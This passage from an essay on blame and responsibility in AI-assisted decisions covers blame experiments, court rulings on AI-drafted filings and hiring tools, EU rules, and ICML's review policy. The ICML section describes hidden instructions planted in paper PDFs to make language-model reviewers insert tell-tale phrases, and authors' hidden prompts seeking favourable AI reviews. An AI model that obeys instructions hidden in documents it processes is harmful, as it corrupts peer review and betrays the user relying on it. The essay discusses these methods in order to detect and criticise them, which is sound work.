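In the advice experiment, the judge always followed the advice and participants rated only the adviser, so the experiment can't show whether AI advice reduces the blame on the decision-maker. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports ratings of both the decision-maker and the AI. Its 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching. The driver had an AI assistant, switched either on or off, that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The cars either crashed or did not. Another 194 participants read about a crash with a warning device that did not use AI. The table gives the change in responsibility when the device was on instead of off, on a scale from −100 to 100.

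| | Driver | Device |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Plain device, crash | −17 | −14 |

Participants gave the AI assistant much more credit when a crash was avoided than responsibility when one happened. After a crash, they rated the driver's responsibility 68 points higher than the assistant's. They assigned the assistant some responsibility even though they described it as a tool, and it made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated.

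Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a warning device only if it uses AI. The device's own responsibility rating is good evidence for this, since it rose with AI and fell slightly without it, but the evidence from the driver's rating is weaker. The driver's rating dropped 17 points with a plain device that had no AI. The regression found no significant effect, yet the 95% interval for the drop, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. The drop with AI was 11 points larger, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. A plain device may therefore excuse a driver nearly as much as an AI one does.

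### When the human overrules the AI

Advice can also make a person look worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. One group read nothing about AI. The other four read that an AI had also examined the image, and each group got different details about the AI.

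AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist legally culpable if the AI had found the abnormality. Telling them the AI's error rates reduced this effect. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, by AZmed, which sells radiology AI software, reports that 72.9% of participants found against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were more lenient if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

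It makes sense that error rates mattered. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags nine of those 10 along with 90 healthy scans. Only one flag in eleven is correct, so a careful radiologist has to dismiss most of the flags. Jurors who know only that the AI was right about this patient may think she ignored an obvious warning.

The same team later tested whether the order of work matters. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that had caused permanent brain damage. One group was told that the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and the other that she had also read it beforehand. Jurors were less inclined to hold her liable if she had read it twice. They seem to have taken the extra reading as a sign of care rather than as a second miss. AJMC (2026) points out that it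 is still unknown whether a second reading would protect her when the AI also misses the abnormality. Real jurors would also hear witnesses and deliberate together.

The caseworker agreed with her tool when she refused the man with epilepsy. If people judge caseworkers as they judged the radiologists, they would be harsher on a colleague who overruled the tool by refusing a claimant with a score of 70. That could give caseworkers another reason to follow the score, because the software contributes to their mistake if they follow a wrong score but not if they overrule a correct one.

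### What delegation does to the person who delegates

These experiments measured observers' judgments, but people who hand a decision to an AI may also judge themselves differently. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, used a dictator game, in which one participant divides $10 between herself and a stranger who has no say. She could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% of participants chose this option, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than those who did not. A comparison group could instead use an ordinary computer program that followed the same procedure.

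Participants whom Tontrup and Sprigman classed as prosocial, meaning that they generally gave weight to other people's interests, were more likely than selfish ones to use ChatGPT. Because participants chose whether to use it, those who did may have been less generous to begin with, but this result counts against that explanation. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it. These results fit the idea that people who would feel guilty about keeping the money look for something to share the guilt with.

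Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, removed the selfish motive by having participants choose between two donations that did not affect their own pay. The default was $5 for a mosquito net for one child, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. Those who delegated would never learn the result.

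Of 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated when they could delegate to an AI and 6.75% when they could delegate to a person. Another experiment, with 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, confirmed the difference and also compared real with hypothetical donations.

| Share who delegated | To an AI | To a person |
|---|---|---|
| Real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

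When the donation was real, people became more willing to delegate to an AI but less willing to delegate to another person. Those who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI. The experiment can't establish whether delegating made them feel less responsible, because people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

Hüholt and Szech think that participants convinced themselves to trust the AI so that they could avoid the choice. In the groups that could delegate to an AI, ratings of its moral ability averaged 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. In the groups that could delegate only to a person, the average rating of the AI was 2.47 in both cases. This pattern supports their explanation, but the change is small (0.17 standard deviations). When the students explained in their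 own words why they had delegated, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would decide better and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Some participants may simply have believed the AI was better.

They had little evidence for that belief. The researchers had told them nothing about how the AI worked, and had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. Delegating to it therefore meant relying indirectly on other participants' choices.

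A caseworker who doesn't want to decide might likewise come to think more highly of the score when a refusal would have serious consequences. But the donation experiment offered two good causes and no correct answer, while a benefit claim has rules and evidence to guide the decision. She would also see the score and sign the letter herself, whereas the participants handed over the whole decision.

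People who delegate decisions may be wrong to expect others to excuse them. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. In another, by Feier and colleagues, observers punished people less for a bad outcome if those people had delegated to a machine. These findings are compatible, because someone may disapprove of handing a decision to a machine but still be less angry with the person who did so once it has gone wrong.

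### Why the findings seem to conflict

Earlier studies disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In their review, Carro and Lagnado cite two studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved. But Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. In a study that used a story about farming, participants blamed a robot less than a person or a company that had made the same decision. In a study of mental health care, people blamed humans and AI similarly.

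Part of the disagreement comes from whom the AI is compared with. In the story where Brown only asks for money, the AI scores 74 for blame. That is 24 points more than Brown, who gave it the instruction, but 20 points less than a human who does the hacking instead. A researcher could therefore use the same rating to report that people blame the AI more than Brown or less than a human in its place.

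Blame also depends on what the AI contributes. Brown's AI chose a crime he had not asked for, which gave him an excuse. The radiologist's AI correctly warned her, which made her error harder to excuse. Both results fit the ordinary idea that people are more to blame for harm they had reason to expect. In the driving story, the assistant also provides a warning, yet participants held the driver less responsible when it was on. They may have thought that it should have prevented the crash, while the mock jurors knew that the radiologist had dismissed a correct result.

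Participants also answered different questions. Lima and colleagues found almost no difference between human and AI advisers in blame but a clear one in authority, so researchers who asked only about "responsibility" could find a difference or none. The mock jurors were deciding whether one party was legally liable, not how to divide blame between a radiologist and her software.

Blame can also depend on who is judging. Hüholt and Szech describe work by Dong and Bocian in which people assigned more responsibility to an AI for wrongs they had committed with it than for wrongs other people had committed with one. The caseworker and the claimant may disagree in good faith, with the caseworker thinking the tool was mostly responsible and the claimant thinking the caseworker was.

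### From blame to desert

Participants' ratings show that people blame someone, but not whether they are right to. Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants continued to hold humans causally responsible when an AI had acted with great autonomy. Matthias could accept every rating in the experiments and still argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible in some of these cases. Danaher even expected people to go on looking for someone to punish when no one deserved it.

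The ratings matter more to philosophers who think responsibility depends on how people hold one another responsible, but even they would want to set aside reactions to irrelevant details. For example, describing the software as two components cut Brown's blame by 22 points without changing anything he did, knew or could control. The effect of publishing an AI's error rates is easier to defend, since those rates affect whether the radiologist had good reason to reject its result.

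Experiments can thus help predict when a person will be blamed unfairly. An agency that expects the public to judge a caseworker harshly for overruling a correct score could record her reasons at the time and publish how often the score is wrong. It could do this without agreeing with the public's judgment.

Participants could also blame only the parties the researchers asked about. Brown's story has no employer, the bail study left out the judge, and the mock jurors judged only whether the radiologist was liable. None of these experiments tested whether people would blame a manager who had left too little time for checking. To test this, researchers could tell some participants that the caseworker in the story of the missing neurologist's letter had a target of ten claims a day, tell others that she had a target of thirty, and ask both groups how much they blame her, her manager, the agency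 and the vendor. If both groups blamed the caseworker equally, this would suggest that they overlooked her workload, not that it made no difference to how much blame she deserved.

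## What do courts, laws and journals demand of the person who signs?

A mock juror can blame a radiologist without giving a reason, but a court must state its grounds for holding someone accountable. One possible ground is that the person signed. Courts and lawmakers have also considered the role of whoever shaped the decision or supplied the tool. Academic conferences have punished people for breaking a promise about AI, regardless of the quality of their work.

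### Signing for the content

Lawyers who file documents citing cases that a chatbot invented have had little success blaming the chatbot. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two such matters together in Ayinde v Haringey. In one, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before they use it, and that this duty also applies when they rely on someone else's research. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

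The court held the barrister to her duty as the author without having to settle whether she had used AI, which she denied. It reasoned that she had either cited false cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either could be contempt of court. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about the people who trained and supervised her.

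A federal judge in Alabama was stricter in Johnson v. Dunn in July 2025. She disqualified three lawyers from a prisoner's case over citations that ChatGPT had made up. Only one of them had used ChatGPT, but the other two had let their names appear on the motions without checking the citations.

This strictness is fair because a false citation is easy to find. A solicitor who spent two minutes on each case could look up 45 in an hour and a half, and a search for an invented case would find nothing, which is a warning. The caseworker who refused the man with epilepsy had no such warning, because every record in the summary was real but the summary left out information. Her agency also chose the system she used, whereas the lawyers chose their own research methods.

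Judges also sign their decisions. In State v. Loomis (2016), the COMPAS case, the ruling depended on the judge's independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis had also objected that he could not see how the tool weighed its factors, because its maker treated that as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the information about him that the tool used, and it required reports containing a score to warn judges of the tool's limits.

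The caseworker could probably have met the Loomis standard by citing the two records she had checked, and the refusal would still have been wrong. The system had selected those records and calculated the score, so reasons she drew from them were not really independent of it. The standard works better when the judge also has evidence from another source, such as a hearing.

### When the vendor may have to answer

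Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants, instead of the employers that rejected him. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of his case to go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*).

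The relevant anti-discrimination statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. The court held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleges, its customers had delegated to its tools the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. It made no difference whether a person or a program did that job. By contrast, the court said, the maker of a spreadsheet program is not an agent when an employer uses the program to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over forty, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

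At the hearing, the court had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that employers unaware of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be, and the court called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". The court closed this legal responsibility gap by adding a responsible party. Employers remain liable, since they cannot escape their duties by delegating them.

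The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he did not allege facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate. It let him pursue his claims that the tools had a discriminatory effect.

Treating Workday as an agent is difficult because an agent in common law is normally subject to the principal's control, and employers cannot inspect the rules by which Workday's tools rank people. Chang replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that a right of control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. An employer can override a rejection, switch off a feature or end the contract.

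According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, Workday said in a statement that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. On Chang's argument, the claim about control partly works against Workday, because its customers' control is one of the things that would make it their agent. The claim that the tools don't make decisions is a stronger defence, because an employer that read every application and ignored the tool's recommendations would not have delegated much to Workday.

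No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age claim. In July 2026 Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on that claim (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined it, and in November Workday asked the judge to disband the group. *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report on Boursorama, says Workday also opposes a class action that could cover millions of applicants. The judge is due to hold a hearing on the class action in March 2027.

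Workday argues that no common evidence shows it made hiring decisions for its customers. This could matter in a case like that of the north and south benefits offices, which use the same tool, though only the southern caseworkers almost always follow its score. A court that asked only what the tool was for would treat the offices alike, but one that asked how much caseworkers relied on it would need evidence from each office.

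If the court's test applied to benefits, the vendor might be the agency's agent for the score, which weighs the evidence about a claimant. The retrieval step caused the mistake, but it only matches claim numbers, so it looks more like the spreadsheet. A vendor could therefore be an agent for the part of its product that worked as designed but not for the part that failed.

### European rules on scores and oversight

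The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA had argued that the lender made the decision.

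As in Mobley's case, the court wanted to prevent a gap. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have asked the lender how SCHUFA had calculated her score, but the lender would not have known. SCHUFA knew, but it could have replied that it had made no decision.

The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly". If the two benefits offices were in the EU, the south office's score could well count as an automated decision despite the signature on every letter, while the north office's score would be much less likely to. Under the American approach, a company could be the employers' agent in both kinds of office, because that approach concerns the job the customer delegated.

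The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, such as the vendor, and deployers, such as the agency. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The table shows three articles relevant to the benefits office.

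| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, stay alert to automation bias and override it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain to a person affected by a decision what role the system played and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

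Articles 14 and 26 place the burden on the organisations around the caseworker. An agency that gave her twenty claims a day and no time to search the archive would struggle to show that it had supported her oversight. The articles do not require reviewers to catch a given share of errors, which the mammography experiments suggest is harder to achieve than supporting them.

Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, so an agency cannot avoid it by having someone sign. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on that wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections contain both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the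 provider's duty to give the deployer the information it would need for an explanation. It is therefore doubtful whether a claimant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if nobody was careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a defective AI tool misses a tumour and a patient is injured as a result, she can claim compensation from the manufacturer no matter which radiologist signed the report.

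The directive would not help the man with epilepsy recover his lost benefit. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. It also would not apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline.

### Punishing a broken promise

Reviewers of academic papers also make judgments that other people's careers depend on. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for its 2026 reviewers. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish a review. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and nobody who strongly preferred B had to work under A.

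The organisers then tested whether reviewers on the strict track had followed its rules (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each paper, they drew two random phrases from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in its PDF telling any language model to use both when writing a review. A human reader would not normally see the instruction. The list allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use the right two by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review on the strict track at 0.0001, and a person also inspected each flagged review.

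ICML caught 506 reviewers who had used models in 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total. It removed those reviews, and 51 reviewers who had used models in more than half of their reviews were also removed from the pool. Of the 506, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", whom authors had designated to review other papers in return for submitting their own. ICML therefore rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions.

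The hidden phrases are strong evidence that a model wrote a review, but their absence is weak evidence that a person did. Most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time in tests, so a model would sometimes have ignored it. A reviewer could also have found the instruction or rewritten the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer.

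They also say they make no claim about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. ICML punished reviewers for breaking a rule they had agreed to, so even an excellent review could lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own paper. Breaking the rule is a clear and fair ground for holding the reviewer to account, but a less comfortable one for penalizing co-authors, whose paper was rejected although they may have known nothing about the review.

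Ye (2026) objects in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that detection does not show which parts of a review someone delegated or whether they could defend it. One reviewer might accept a model's criticism of a paper after checking it carefully, while another might submit an objection they can't explain. The hidden phrases could expose both reviewers. Ye is right, but ICML had a reason to prefer a rule it could check, because a conference with tens of thousands of reviews can search them for two phrases much more easily than it can find out what each reviewer understood.

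A reviewer's rule-breaking does not excuse an author's misconduct. In 2025 some authors hid instructions in their papers to obtain favourable reviews from language models. ICML, quoted in Willison (2025), called this misconduct even though reviewers were not allowed to use models. It reasoned by comparison that a person who bribes a reviewer is also at fault, even though the reviewer must not take bribes. But it accepted hidden prompts meant to detect AI reviews.

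A second machine-learning conference, ICLR, instead let authors and reviewers use language models in 2026, but they had to disclose it and were responsible for the output. ICLR rejects papers if their authors relied extensively on a model without disclosing it. It also bans false claims and invented data, whether or not anyone used AI. This ban resembles the High Court's approach in Ayinde because it holds people responsible for the content of their work.

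### Why so few people disclose

Few researchers seem to follow the rules on disclosing AI use. Mirończuk reports a study by the researchers He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI, but only about 0.1% of the papers examined from 2023 onwards disclosed any use. The rate rose from roughly 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. If one paper in ten had used a model in a way that called for disclosure, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean that 99% of those papers did not disclose it.

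The true proportion is uncertain, because not every use calls for disclosure. Resnik and Hosseini, whose proposal Mirończuk describes, would require disclosure only for intentional and substantial use, such as producing evidence that affects a study's conclusions. Disclosure would be optional for editing, so researchers who used a model only to correct their English would not have to report it. But He and Bu also found statistical signs of much wider use, and it seems unlikely that nearly all of it was editing.

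People may also have good reason to expect a penalty. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans judged researchers who had delegated part of their work. Participants found delegating to a language model less acceptable than delegating to a PhD student. They also trusted researchers who used the model less with future projects and expected their results to be less accurate. Participants weren't told whether the researcher had checked the output, so a fuller disclosure might have reduced the penalty. Other scientists might also have reacted differently.

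Journalists face a similar problem. Ye discusses a 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues, who interviewed managers, editors and reporters in Chinese newsrooms. Many used AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but often hid this from colleagues, who might have thought them lazy or careless. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which workers hide their methods and see only other people's finished work. Newsroom staff then never discuss which uses are harmless and which hand an editor's judgment to the AI.

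Suppose a journalist would lose the equivalent of £100 in credit by disclosing her use of AI, and the equivalent of £1,000 if her editor found out she had hidden it. If she considered only these losses, she would disclose only if the chance of discovery was above 10%. The newsroom could raise that chance by monitoring for AI use, as ICML did with its hidden phrases, but she might switch to a private tool. It could also reduce what she loses by disclosing. Ye recommends this approach, with channels for disclosing AI use without immediate punishment and credit for verifying facts and interpreting sources.

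### What a signature or a disclosure proves

Ye calls the underlying problem "unowned judgment", meaning a judgment that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution is willing to stand behind. The caseworker's signature shows that she issued the refusal and accepted the formal duty to answer for it, which seems to rule out unowned judgment, but she could have signed without reading the file.

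A disclosure proves even less about the judgment. If the agency printed "prepared with the help of an AI system" on every letter, claimants would at least know there was a system to ask about. But the sentence would be the same whether the caseworker had searched the whole archive or only glanced at the score. More detail would help, but a caseworker's statement that she had "reviewed the AI summary" would still not show whether she could defend the refusal, which Mirończuk calls authorial warrant.

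A person can also be prepared to stand behind a judgment without being able to explain it. If the head of the agency announced that she stood behind every refusal, the refusals would have an owner by Ye's definition, although she might know nothing about the man's seizures. Ye addresses this with "judgment ownership checkpoints", points at which someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take charge of any correction. In peer review, these might be the assessment of a paper's novelty and weaknesses and the final recommendation.

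In the benefits office, different people would be accountable for different judgments, which a single signature on the letter hides. The caseworker could answer for the conclusion that the man's seizures were too infrequent, because she can read medical records. She could not answer for the cutoff of 50, which managers set, or the weights behind the score, which only the vendor knows.

Ye's proposal comes from a short position paper with two illustrative cases, and nobody has yet shown that checkpoints work. An obvious risk is that people will complete them as a formality. The barrister in Ayinde had already put her name to a document that she had a professional duty to get right. Her lack of ownership became clear only when the court asked where the cases had come from and she could not explain coherently.

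A conference could question its reviewers in the same way. ICML's figures imply roughly 80,000 reviews. Its organisers could pick 800 at random and spend 15 minutes asking each reviewer to defend one objection, which would take 200 hours. The questioning would expose reviewers who had written careless objections without AI, whom the hidden phrases could not catch. A reviewer on the strict track who had used a model but could defend every point would pass, despite having broken their promise.

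## What keeps a judgment's warrant with a particular person?

A reviewer's warrant for an objection is whatever entitles her to put it forward as correct, and a conference that asked her to defend the objection would be testing that warrant. Warrant does not guarantee truth. A patient who believes a competent doctor has warrant even when the doctor is wrong, while someone who guesses the right diagnosis has none. The caseworker had some warrant for thinking that the man with epilepsy did not qualify, since two medical records supported her conclusion. The rest of her warrant depended on software whose workings she did not know.

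In "Content Preservation" (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge divided warrant into justification and entitlement. A person has a justification if she has reasons for her belief that she can call to mind. She has an entitlement if she may rely on a source without being able to explain why it is reliable. A small child who sees a dog is entitled to believe it is there, though he cannot explain why eyesight is reliable. Burge thought that people are similarly entitled to believe one another. When a speaker presents an intelligible statement as true, the hearer may accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to.

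Burge argued that intelligible statements normally come from a rational source. Language models weaken that link, because a model can write a clear summary of a medical file after processing only half of it. Some philosophers also reject Burge's default and hold that a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) points out that this dispute now has a counterpart for AI. On the stricter view, the caseworker needed evidence that the summary was complete. If Burge's default extends to software, she could assume it was complete until something suggested otherwise, and nothing did before the appeal.

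### Reasoning, instruments and other people's word

Suppose the caseworker wants to know how often the man has seizures. She could count them in his hospital records, read the number from a wristband that detects them, or ask his neurologist. Other people wrote the hospital records, but she does the counting herself, so if she finds nine seizures in nine weeks, she can go through the entries again with anyone who doubts the total.

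Someone who relies on a wristband's seizure log cannot retrace how the device detected each seizure, but she can justify relying on it if she knows how it performed in tests. If it gave no false alarms and missed one seizure in ten, a log of nine seizures would suggest that the wearer had about ten.

A test record can also mislead. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see, with only the output of a program that tells dogs from wolves in photographs. The program has a high reported success rate, but every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, and it identifies wolves by the snow. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how well it would identify a wolf on grass. The benefits tool might likewise have done well in trials that contained no old claim numbers. Babushkina argues that before acting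 on such an output, a responsible decision-maker has to assess whether it gives her a reason to believe anything.

Relying on another person's word differs from relying on an instrument. Richard Moran argued in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) that a speaker who tells someone something does more than supply evidence, as a footprint or a photograph might. The speaker also assures the hearer that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. Because of this, as Sanford Goldberg and Benjamin McMyler have described, a hearer who is challenged on what she learned can pass the challenge back to the speaker.

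Suppose the neurologist tells the caseworker that the man has weekly seizures, and her manager produces a diary showing only one a month. She can ask the neurologist to explain the difference, and he has to defend or withdraw what he told her. She must still answer for trusting him, for example by showing that he had examined the man recently, but nobody expects her to interpret the brain scans.

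She cannot pass a challenge back to a summarising model in the same way. Bell explains that most philosophical accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, and there is little reason to think current models have intentions. Bell proposes that philosophers treat models as if they were human testifiers when working out questions such as how far to defer to them. That may help the caseworker decide whether to rely on a summary. But the comparison fails when she needs someone to take responsibility for the summary, because the model gave her no assurance that it could later be held to.

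She might turn to the vendor instead. The vendor can answer for how often its summaries leave something out, but it never told her anything about this man. Its engineers can defend the tool in general, but not the claim that his seizures are infrequent. Linking each sentence of the summary to the record behind it would reduce this problem. The caseworker could then refer a question about his seizures to the doctor who wrote that record, though the links would not help her with a record the summary had missed.

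### Authorial warrant

Mirończuk requires researchers who use AI to have authorial warrant. This is closer to Burge's justification than to his entitlement, because a researcher must be able to defend the claims in her contribution. In practice, she meets this requirement if she can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating a model's output as sufficient. She may say that she noticed a pattern in her data with a model's help, but she must also be able to show that the pattern is there.

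Few scientists could meet this standard for everything in their papers. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics article with 99 authors, who depended on one another's skills and none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or some knowledge belongs only to a group.

In a 2025 article that Mirończuk discusses, Neil Levy argues that journals cannot exclude AI from authorship simply because it cannot answer for a paper. Often nobody can answer for the whole of a highly collaborative paper, he points out. Mirończuk takes up an option Levy considers, making each contributor responsible only for her own part. A physicist would not have to defend the statistics herself, because she could refer questions to the statistician.

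That answers Hardwig well as long as there is a person at every link in the chain. If a model did the statistics and nobody checked them, the physicist would have no one to refer questions to, even though the article might look the same. Dependence on others does not remove a group's warrant, but the group has to know who holds each part of that warrant.

Overall control of a text is not enough for authorial warrant either. Luciano Floridi uses the term "distant writing" for literature that a person produces by setting requirements for a model and selecting from its output. He considers this person a designer who remains accountable for the finished work. Mirończuk accepts the comparison with scientific writing only in part, because approving a sentence can make an event part of a novel but cannot make a scientific result true.

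Mirończuk lists six functions that researchers commonly delegate.

| Function | What can go wrong | How to check | What the researcher should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and editing | The meaning shifts | Compare the versions | Understand and accept any change |
| Searching the literature | Invented sources, omissions | Check the cited sources | Say why this literature matters |
| Programming and analysis | Faulty code or assumptions | Run tests against reference data | Explain the procedure |
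| Interpretation | She adopts someone else's frame | Consider other readings | Defend her reading |
| Choice of method | The results shift unnoticed | Give a defensible account of the choice | Justify the method for her question |
| Conceptual framing | The model takes over her question | Reconstruct the assumptions herself | Say whether the question is still hers |

Checking the cited sources would expose an invented article but not one that was left out. Framing is probably the hardest function to check afterwards, because it influences which evidence seems relevant. A researcher who has adopted a model's framing may find that all her evidence fits it.

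None of this rules out using a model for more than clerical work. Mirończuk used models to find counterarguments and hidden assumptions in his own article, and says he evaluated their output and remains fully responsible for the result.

### The refusal, claim by claim

Mirończuk wrote about research, but the caseworker's refusal also combines several claims, and she has a different basis for each.

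| Claim | What the system did | Her own basis | Can she defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man has epilepsy | Retrieved the diagnosis | She read it in a record | Yes, and she can refer questions to his doctor |
| Weekly seizures would qualify him | Nothing | She knows the rules | Yes |
| His seizures were less frequent when the two records were written | Summarised the records | She read both | Yes |
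| They are still less frequent | Presented the summary as current | None beyond the older records | Only if nothing newer exists |
| No other record matters | Searched under the current claim number | None | No |
| A score of 31 counts against him | Calculated the score | The agency told her how to read it | No; the vendor and the managers would have to |
| He does not qualify | Drafted the refusal | All of the claims above | No |

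She can defend three of the seven claims without qualification. The refusal fails because it depends on the claim that no other record matters. That claim is not in the letter, so a manager testing her warrant would have to ask about the letter's assumptions as well as its text.

Her failure to defend that claim does not show she was careless. On Burge's more generous view, she may have been entitled to assume the search was complete, even though she could not justify the assumption. The agency could have given her a justification by testing the search on archived files and telling staff the results. The tests could also have revealed the fault.

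A harder problem is that a person can defend a claim with reasons that didn't lead her to it. Suppose one caseworker reads the two records and concludes that the man's seizures are too infrequent. Another sees the score of 31, decides to refuse him, and then finds the same two records to support her decision. Both can defend the claim equally well. Philosophers distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief because of those reasons. Authorial warrant is a capacity to defend a claim, so it seems to require only having good reasons.

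The difference matters because the second caseworker might have found equally plausible reasons to grant the benefit if the score had been 70. Her manager could test this by giving the same file to 200 caseworkers, showing half of them a score of 31 and the other half a score of 70. If 60 of those who see the 31 refuse the claim but only 20 of those who see the 70 do, the score must have made the difference for about 40 of the 60. All 60 might still write down sensible reasons from the file, and no amount of questioning about those reasons would show which caseworkers had started from the score.

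Mirończuk wants researchers to be able to state where their own judgment confirmed or overrode a model's output. But people may not know this about themselves, so it would be more reliable for the caseworker to record her view of the file before she sees the score. If she then changed her mind, she could use that record to explain what the score had added.

Some evidence suggests that attempting a task first also helps people think independently later. Mirończuk describes a study by Wong and Qiu (2026) in which participants solved creative problems. Those who used ChatGPT freely did better while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they worked without it. Participants who came up with their own ideas first, then used ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them, did best on the later task without it.

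He also discusses two studies of memory. In a small study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who had used a language model were less able to quote from their own essays immediately afterwards. In a randomised study by Barcaui, students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored lower on a test 45 days later than students who had used traditional methods. The appeal tribunal heard the epileptic man's case after four months, by which time a caseworker who had adopted the system's reasons might not remember them.

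These findings come from creative problems and student work, so they provide only indirect support for changing the order of work in a benefits office. Mirończuk also treats them as limited signals. He suggests questioning contributors live, without a model to help them, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this assesses authorial warrant fairly or effectively. How well a caseworker explains a decision might depend on her confidence rather than on the quality of the decision.

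### When a more accurate system decides

Requiring a person to reach every conclusion herself can lead to more mistakes. In the earlier example, the caseworker made 150 mistakes in 1,000 claims when she decided alone, but 36 when she followed the tool except on claims with old numbers. If the agency required her to decide every claim alone, 114 more people in every 1,000 would get the wrong decision, and some of them would lose an income they were owed.

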